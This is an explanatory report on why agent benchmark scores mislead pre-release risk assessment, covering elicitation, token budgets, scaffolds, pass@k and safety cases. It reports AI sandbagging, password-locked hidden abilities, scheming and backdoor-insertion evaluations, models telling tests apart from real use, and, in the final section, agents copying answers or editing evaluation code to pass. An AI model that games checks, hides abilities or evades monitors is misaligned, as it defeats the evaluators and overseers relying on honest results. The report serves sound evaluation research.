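# What the gap between agent benchmarks and real-world performance means for risk assessment before release

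## How a test score becomes a claim about risk

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Before release, developers and government institutes test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores help determine whether a model is released, to whom, and with what safeguards. But a score can greatly understate what the agent could do for a determined user, such as a criminal group willing to spend weeks getting an attack to work. It can also overstate how reliably the agent will do ordinary office work.

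In early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, said in its call for comments *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on AI testing, lists three further difficulties in testing agents: how reliable the agent is, how evaluators design its scaffold, and how they configure the sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where the test runs.

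The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a stopping rule. The same model can do far better in one scaffold than in another, so a score measures the model and its set-up together. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance on a task. It covers prompts, tools, the scaffold, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write in one attempt) and sometimes fine-tuning (extra training on that kind of task). Underelicitation means putting too little effort into this, so that the score falls below what a determined user could get from the model.

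A second distinction is between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a network but nearly always refuse to. Tests for severe harm concentrate on capability, because a persistent user may get past a refusal but cannot talk a model into a skill it lacks. Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle that a particular actor faces on a credible path to harm. Instructions for enriching uranium do little for someone without centrifuges. Many developers have also published capability thresholds, levels at which they say they will add safeguards or withhold release. Much of the argument over test scores is about whether a model falls below one of these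 thresholds.

### Four steps from risk to number

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, breaks a capability evaluation into four steps. Assessors specify a measure of the risk, build a substitute ("proxy") task that resembles the dangerous one, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that result to the real setting. The essay defines "capability evaluation" more strictly than everyday usage does. The result is supposed to be an upper limit on the model's score on the risk measure in a given deployment, whereas an ordinary benchmark score is closer to an average.

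In Redwood's example, a company lets a model write its software and worries that the model might plant backdoors. The risk measure is the number of backdoors over the whole deployment. The substitute task is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to insert a backdoor while being monitored. A red team (people who play the adversary) then pushes the model towards the most promising attacks, and statisticians turn the results into a cautious estimate for the company's real code.

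*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same chain to cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one starts from a risk model with an actor, a method and a target. For example, the AI system might raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacking critical national infrastructure. The substitute tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. The passing line is the score a real apprentice would get. Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the easiest routes to harm, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

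A risk assessment can go wrong at the first step if the assessors misunderstand how harm happens. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that such harm would require both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. The reviewers found cases of severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These accidents were caused by humans, so they do not show that Gemini was dangerous, but they weaken the assumption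 that severe harm requires stealth. If access to a privileged system is enough, a low stealth score does not rule out severe harm, even if the test measured stealth accurately.

At the second step, the substitute task can be a poor match for the real one. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to pick tasks its model does badly on, and that skills may combine in ways that scores on separate tasks don't measure. The passing score can also be wrong. A score of 40% means little until someone has measured how an apprentice does on the same exercises, and volunteers in a baseline experiment may not try as hard as a criminal would. Substitute tasks can also overstate risk, because a tidy exercise with a clear goal may be easier than the messy job it represents.

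The third step fails when evaluators do not get the model to do its best work. Goemans and colleagues use the term "prosaic underelicitation" for cases where the testers were not thorough enough. Redwood Research lists some stranger causes. A model may underperform on purpose (sandbag), keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after training meant to make it purely helpful, or imitate how a person would do the task when a less human strategy suits it better. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts might well have made it worse. Errors at this step can also raise a score, if a faulty scorer credits work that the agent did not do.

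Extrapolation is the last step and often the weakest. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the DeepMind case, they assessed the model's test results separately from how far those results carry over to deployment. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same split verdict on situational awareness. They did not give probabilities because these would have been too subjective. Part of the problem was that the case did not define its key terms. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people. In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers held the argument to the standard of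 a release decision without knowing whether the company had used it to decide anything.

### What a failed test proves

A passed test supports a firmer conclusion about an agent's ability than a failed one. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that completing a task sets a lower bound on ability, because the agent can do at least that much. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have elicited it, and the failure alone isn't enough to determine which.

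One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task. Showing that it cannot is much harder, because it would have to fail with every combination of prompt, tools, scaffold and budget within a user's reach, and evaluators have tried only a few of them.

Barnett and Thiergart's main example is from 2024 and uses a model that is long out of date, but the mechanism still applies. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Anyone who had treated 5% as the model's ceiling would have underestimated it by a factor of fourteen.

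A test score is also limited as a lower bound on an agent's ability, because a success proves the ability only under test conditions. An agent that answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly should get about 60% right on further questions from that set, but the score doesn't show how well it would perform against a live network.

All this bears hardest on what safety researchers call an inability claim: the argument that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues contrast it with two other arguments, that safeguards will stop the model ("control") and that the model will behave well even though it could do harm ("trustworthiness"). Inability is the simplest of these, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, openly or not. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what such a claim has to establish:

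- A red team has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause unacceptable outcomes.
- Its substitute tasks are such that a system which fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
- The system will go on failing as people modify it, or as it learns, during the period of deployment.
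- The red team is about as good as the users and the AI system at finding strategies for harm.

Only the third item is a test result. The rest are about the evaluators, their methods and the future, and a reader who sees only the score cannot check them.

How much effort a red team needs depends on whose misuse it is simulating. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model. No team could simulate the whole machine-learning research community, which matters if anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and keep improving them. Barnett and Thiergart likewise expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but doubt that they can match a state. Goemans and colleagues say light elicitation may be enough for unskilled actors, but for sophisticated ones, testers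 should keep revising prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train on, so they recommend cautious thresholds to leave a safety margin. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to match elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers, and to use at least state-of-the-art methods.

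Barnett and Thiergart hold that behavioural tests cannot set upper bounds on a model's abilities with current methods, while Redwood Research regards the strength of elicitation as a messy empirical question that sometimes has a good answer. The two positions are closer on misuse by people, since Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators then need to find only what a human adversary could find. Evaluators can therefore defend a claim of inability if they make it conditional, saying that nobody with less than a certain amount of skill, money and time could get this model to do X with the methods known today. That claim goes out of date as methods improve after release. It is also less reassuring about risks from a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

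Developers sometimes cannot make even the conditional claim. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### One success, or every success

An agent may behave differently each time it attempts a task, so its chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets and how many of them must succeed. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers write as pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, written pass^k.

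If an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts (p = 0.3, k = 10), it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 0.0006% chance, or one in 170,000, of succeeding every time. The first number matters to the target of an attack if the attacker needs to get in only once in ten tries, and if failed attempts use few resources and don't raise the alarm. The second matters to a customer who needs the agent to process ten refunds correctly. An agent with a 30% score can therefore be a serious threat in the first case and useless in the second.

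At k = 1 both formulas reduce to p, so a score from single attempts does not distinguish the two situations. Yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers report only that score, too often from a single run.

The formulas hold for one task at a time, and putting a benchmark's average into them gives badly wrong answers. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each task. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.70% of attempts. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once and 10.93% of them all twenty times. With p set to 0.517 for every task, the formulas would have predicted almost exactly 100% and 0.0002%. They miss because the agent nearly always gets some tasks right and nearly always gets others wrong, so fewer tasks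 succeed at least once, and more succeed every time, than the average implies. Assessors who want either number therefore have to run each task repeatedly.

Those repeats can change how models compare. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by about nine points on single attempts (66.50% to 57.37%) and by about thirty points on success in all twenty (47.53% to 17.60%). *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, reports a change in ranking on a small set of 25 tasks with eight attempts each. In one of its settings, a Grok model completed 80% of the tasks at least once, a Gemini model 76% and a Claude Opus model 68%. But Opus completed 24% of the tasks on all eight attempts, while Grok completed 4% and Gemini none. A buyer who needs consistent success could therefore rank the models differently from a security assessor who needs to know whether a model can succeed at all,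 and both rankings would be correct.

Repeated runs also help quantify how weak the evidence from a failed test is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k from N recorded attempts, which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. If all N attempts failed, the estimate is zero for every k, and the usual formula for its standard error also gives zero, but the true success rate is still uncertain. An agent with a true success rate of 5% will fail all ten attempts in about 60% of ten-attempt tests, yet a user who makes a hundred attempts with that agent has a probability above 99% of succeeding at least once.

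### The evaluation gap and its two costs

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries, made "evaluation gap" the common name for this problem. The 2026 edition defines the gap as the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict either real-world usefulness or real-world risk. Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate a system's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They also note that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts chosen, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

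Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limitations. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score, while sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which researchers have observed in experiments, lowers it. Second, benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, no set of tests can anticipate every way a widely used system will fail. They say this applies to propensities as much as to capabilities, and that it has become harder to deal with as models more often distinguish tests from real use.

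A decision-maker can therefore make two main mistakes. The first is to treat a dangerous agent as harmless because it failed a weak test. The developer then releases it without the safeguards it needed, and much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. If the release included the weights, nobody can recall them. The second is to treat an erratic agent as dependable because it did well on a clean benchmark. This first harms the organisation using the agent and that organisation's customers, and the harm may take time to surface. Some of the failures that Li and colleagues documented were updates to the wrong record, which an agent could make while reporting that the job was done. Over time, poor evaluation may also hold back uses that would have worked. This follows from the argument in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI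 policy site, that better evaluation would raise trust and speed adoption.

Too much caution also causes harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave society exposed. No single correction to the scores resolves this. An assessor who lowers every score because benchmarks overstate performance will underrate dangerous abilities, while raising every score to allow for weak elicitation will lead to approving agents for work they cannot do reliably.

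## Small compute budgets and weak elicitation understate capability

Many evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent can use on a task. An agent that hits the cap fails, even if it was one command away from finishing. For a long time this made little difference in cybersecurity tests, because most models lost track of their work well before the cap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied more recent models with the security company Irregular. Their March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that these models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

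### Why the longest tasks fail first

The longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs for it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human time with token use for 78 cyber tasks and for 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved it, so the trend does not come merely from agents wasting tokens on long tasks. Token use grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These figures grow faster than the fitted exponent suggests, so they are orders of magnitude at best.

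A fixed token budget allows a full attempt at short tasks but cuts off long ones. An evaluator who sees most failures on long tasks may conclude that the agent cannot sustain long work, when it did not have enough tokens to try. AISI found that no model could finish a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with a budget below 30 million tokens. The relationship between task length and tokens needed is noisy, and AISI has tested it only on software and cyber tasks.

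Evaluators can check for this problem by plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time the agent has used t tokens. If a success counts from the moment it occurs, this curve can rise or stay level but never fall, so the score at any cap is a lower bound on the score at a larger one. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the bound is too low, and the slope gives some idea of what is missing. AISI's researchers measure the slope as

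g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the last doubling of the budget took a score from 40% to 43%, g is about 10. They call remaining growth weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than a third of a point.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. The agent may have reached the limit of its ability, or a turn cap, a timeout or a scaffold that handles long records badly may have held it back.

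### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to see how far such curves keep rising. Their main experiment ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. All runs used one simple scaffold. For cybersecurity, they reused earlier AISI data covering ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks.

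They gave the models more room in three ways. The first was the token budget, which was 5 to 30 million per attempt in the main experiment, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on the range. The second was context compaction. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The third was resubmission. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, although a separate model ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model attempted each task five times with no feedback except a notice that its answer had been saved, and five times with feedback on whether the answer was right. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the feedback was a partial score.

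The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that published tests typically allow to the one used in the study. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
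| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard set | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The FrontierMath figure is not very reliable. The study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so each one is worth more than eight percentage points, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable because it was measured on 100 questions, though it varied a lot between models.

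Performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the token budget increased from 1 million to 10 million, according to AISI. The benchmarks seem to gain almost nothing from larger budgets because their typical budgets are already large. An evaluator who tests a software agent with only 1 million tokens will therefore considerably underestimate its capability.

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, by the researchers' measure, and on the capture-the-flag tasks all ten were still improving at 50 million. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only by agents with 10 million tokens or more. Even the results at the study's high budgets are therefore lower bounds on capability, at least for the work that most worries security assessors.

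On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and allow that the plateau may have come from an unsuitable scaffold or from an automated judge that could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

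Newer models gained more from the larger budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to find out why. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of its five attempts. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and they solved those tasks more consistently on five. They used fewer tokens on only four. A small fixed budget can therefore hide a growing part of what each new generation can do. Despite these average gains, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

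How evaluators divide a token budget also affects the result. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. An evaluator with a fixed token budget can therefore underestimate a model by dividing the budget badly.

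### The budget changes the trend as well as the score

Many forecasts of AI progress use a time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a skilled human if an agent can complete it at a given success rate. AISI's standard cyber measurements use an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With these settings, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

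Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of frontier models from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. A government planning its defences around the low-budget trend would expect to have more time than the high-budget trend implies.

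The 14-hour estimate is somewhat doubtful because it is longer than any task the agents attempted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the longest task in the suite at 12 hours and only six tasks at eight hours or more. If tokens were the only constraint, the power law would also predict that a budget 20 times larger could fit tasks at least 20 times longer, but the horizon grew only about sevenfold. Either the agents were also limited by ability, or the suite has too few long tasks to show the full gain.

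AISI keeps the low cap because the newest models otherwise succeed too often to calculate a horizon, and because a constant budget makes models from different years comparable. But the cap can hide some of a model's ability. With 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and once AISI removed the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. Capped scores are useful for tracking progress between models, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

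### When more tokens do not help

Some agents fail with most of their budget unused. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their own abilities into cheap artifacts that could handle large workloads, and gave each run 5 million tokens. It reports that 21 of the 60 runs hit the limit, but that letting those runs continue closed only part of the gap in performance. The agents chose to end the other 39 runs. In one of them, the agent decided that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped.

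Long runs can also become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents by Elo, a chess rating system based on who beats whom. If an agent starts a problem afresh several times and keeps its best answer, its rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens it uses. After the first few context compactions, agents on one long run improved no faster than that, so building on their earlier work helped no more than starting over would have. On one packing puzzle with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. But the best human contestants in programming competitions improved faster than the logarithmic rate as they spent longer on a problem.

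These results make it harder to correct for small budgets. A larger budget is the obvious remedy if attempts are hitting the cap, which evaluators can check in the logs. If the agent gives up early or keeps repeating the same steps, evaluators have to change something else, such as the prompt or how the scaffold handles memory.

### Would a real user have these advantages?

Hardly anyone gives an agent 50 million tokens and a grader to check every answer. An assessor who treated the result of a test run under those conditions as typical might overestimate what an ordinary user could do with the agent.

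The objection about cost is weaker than it sounds. AISI's cyber runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular's most expensive challenges cost close to $100 a run. A criminal group can afford these amounts. Evaluators pay more because they have to run many tasks several times each, but five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost only about $3,550 per model at AISI's average.

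Some users will still want value for money rather than the highest possible score. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and later rises as more money is spent on runs that will fail anyway. An attacker with thousands of possible targets would probably stop near the lowest point. An attacker determined to break into a particular network might spend well beyond it, so the appropriate budget depends on which attackers the assessor is worried about.

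Falling prices also weaken the objection over time. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each halving of token prices should therefore have the same effect for a user who spends no more than before. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. If prices halved twice after release, the success rate for the same money would rise by about ten points without any change to the model.

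The point about feedback is stronger. McFadyen and colleagues say that telling an agent whether it is right is most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, as when code runs or a computer verifies a proof. An attacker can often see whether an exploit worked, but someone asking for expert judgement usually has no such check. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without, though part of the difference may come from simply eliminating wrong answers.

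Even the results without feedback are somewhat inflated, because the scorer gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then made it worse, but did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The high-budget scores are therefore fairly realistic for software, where agents kept the correct answers they found, but much less so for medical advice.

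### The same model in different hands

Tokens are only one part of elicitation. Google's Project Naptime sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark by changing several things at once. According to Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, Meta had shown the model a whole source file and asked for an answer with no reasoning and no tools. Project Naptime let the model reason at length and gave it a debugger, a code browser and Python. Extra attempts alone would have raised the score much less. With Meta's prompt, the best of twenty attempts averaged only 20%.

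Tools mattered less on a second set of tasks, where the model had to make a program crash. After Glazunov and Brand installed a better crash detector, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% on one attempt with the old prompt and 36% with the tools. Repeated attempts helped much more, raising the score with tools to 76%. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs had an unintended easy way to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 55%, so part of the apparent gain from better elicitation came from a flaw in the test.

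Developers' own tests have also understated what their models can do. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports a score of 0.24 on four tasks from RE-Bench, where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is an expert's. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that Anthropic had measured the previous Sonnet at 0.21 on the same tasks, while METR had obtained 0.51 with that model. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's results for the older model was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. Anthropic says that differences in infrastructure make the scores not directly comparable, and the published figures do not show how much each factor contributed. RE-Bench now has little room to measure further improvement, since Claude Opus 4.6 has a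 success rate of 97% on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's run logs.

In the more recent cases, developers improve on a standard set-up. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model speeds up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Its best result was a 190-fold speedup in the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours, so the experimental scaffold raised the model's best result from just under an expert's working day to more than a working week.

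Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were holding the model back, and said it was unclear how far the model was from the relevant capability threshold. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five initially said this was likely or already possible, but none did after follow-up questions. Unlike a benchmark score, the survey covered future elicitation, but it relied on the opinions of the developer's own employees.

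In July 2026 OpenAI got higher scores from its model than an outside tester had. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn and compact its context, which the official test software did not. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet, who created the benchmark, as accepting different settings for different companies' models if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost. An independent evaluator may therefore need a developer's help to test a model properly, even though the developer has an interest in the result.

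More elaborate scaffolds do not always improve performance. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that the coding products sold by Anthropic and OpenAI did not outperform METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon estimate. METR suggests that the products suit work in which a person checks in regularly. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

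Evaluators cannot correct for weak elicitation by adding a fixed allowance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that earlier researchers scored the same Claude model on one coding benchmark at 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. It also cites a study of 33 scaffolds, which found that changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models fairly stable. A stable ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two models, but it does not help an assessor decide whether one of them has crossed an absolute threshold.

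A model may also underperform deliberately. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, and found that fine-tuning was the best way to recover the ability without the password.

### Making elicitation less of a craft

In July 2025 AISI tried to standardise this work with a checklist for its own staff, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It asks researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot before the main experiment. They then look for and fix gross failures, check that the agent is using its tools properly and work through the prompting methods that might help. They also report what did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The protocol leaves the more intuitive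 parts as evolving norms, so two careful teams could still get different results.

AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A team can test once with the methods a novice would know and again with those of a well-equipped group, and report both results.

This tuning can inflate a score if evaluators keep adjusting prompts until they fit the particular questions in a test. The international network of government institutes behind NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance, which refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail, recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts: a few tasks for early exploration, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final part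 while tuning, and they should record every setting they tried and dropped. The guidance does not formally cover agents, though the network says many of the practices apply to them. With agents, the split can leave very few tasks for the final score. A suite of six long tasks would leave one or two.

McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to report the budget, by publishing a curve of performance against tokens instead of a single score, and to compare models at matched budgets over a wide range. The high end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker might achieve, and the low end shows what almost anyone could. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one at which a model's capabilities stop growing. It also hopes to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but has not yet shown that this works.

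### Published research lags behind the models

Policymakers also learn about AI from academic papers, which often combine weak elicitation with an old model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. It compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

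Most papers do not give a testing date, so the auditors estimated many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report dates may also tend to use newer models, or the estimated dates may inflate the main figure. The typical paper was behind in either case, but how far behind is much less certain.

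An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that a result for a small, cheap model with no tools can reach a doctor or a regulator as a statement that AI cannot do the job. They do not claim that the findings are wrong, since a newer model might fail in the same way. Modest handicaps may also compound. If nine independent choices each preserved 95% of a model's performance, 63% would remain (0.95⁹), and at 90% each, 39% would remain. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because in practice the choices interact and can offset one another. Readers can seldom adjust for these handicaps themselves, because only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on.

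## Cheating and faulty scoring distort results both ways

Most benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent can get a misleading score even with a large token budget and a good scaffold. A pass may mean that the agent repaired a bug or that it found the repaired code somewhere in the test files, and a fail may mean that it lacked the necessary skill or a necessary software package.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classified these errors in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* after reading hundreds of agent logs and the reports of several testing bodies. A log, or transcript, is the full record of a run. It contains the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results, and the grading.

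### Undeserved passes and undeserved failures

The simplest way for an agent to inflate its score is to look up the answer. In one cybersecurity benchmark, agents found blog posts containing the hidden strings they were meant to extract. Web-browsing agents found the dataset for their benchmark online, noted in their reasoning that it was a test for AI systems, and copied the answers. Agents also take shortcuts through the task itself. On SWE-Bench, which consists of bugs from real software projects, some agents read a later version of the code in the project's history. Others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success regardless of what they had done. Researchers often call such behaviour "reward hacking".

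Failures that don't reflect a model's ability usually come from mismatches between the model, the scaffold and the test environment. Kirgis and colleagues report that in many agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. Transluce, a research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Prompts can also conflict. In one evaluation, the benchmark's instructions called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's instructions encouraged it to return as much as possible.

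Strict or faulty grading also makes agents look less capable than they are. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly narrow margins for numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of METR tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

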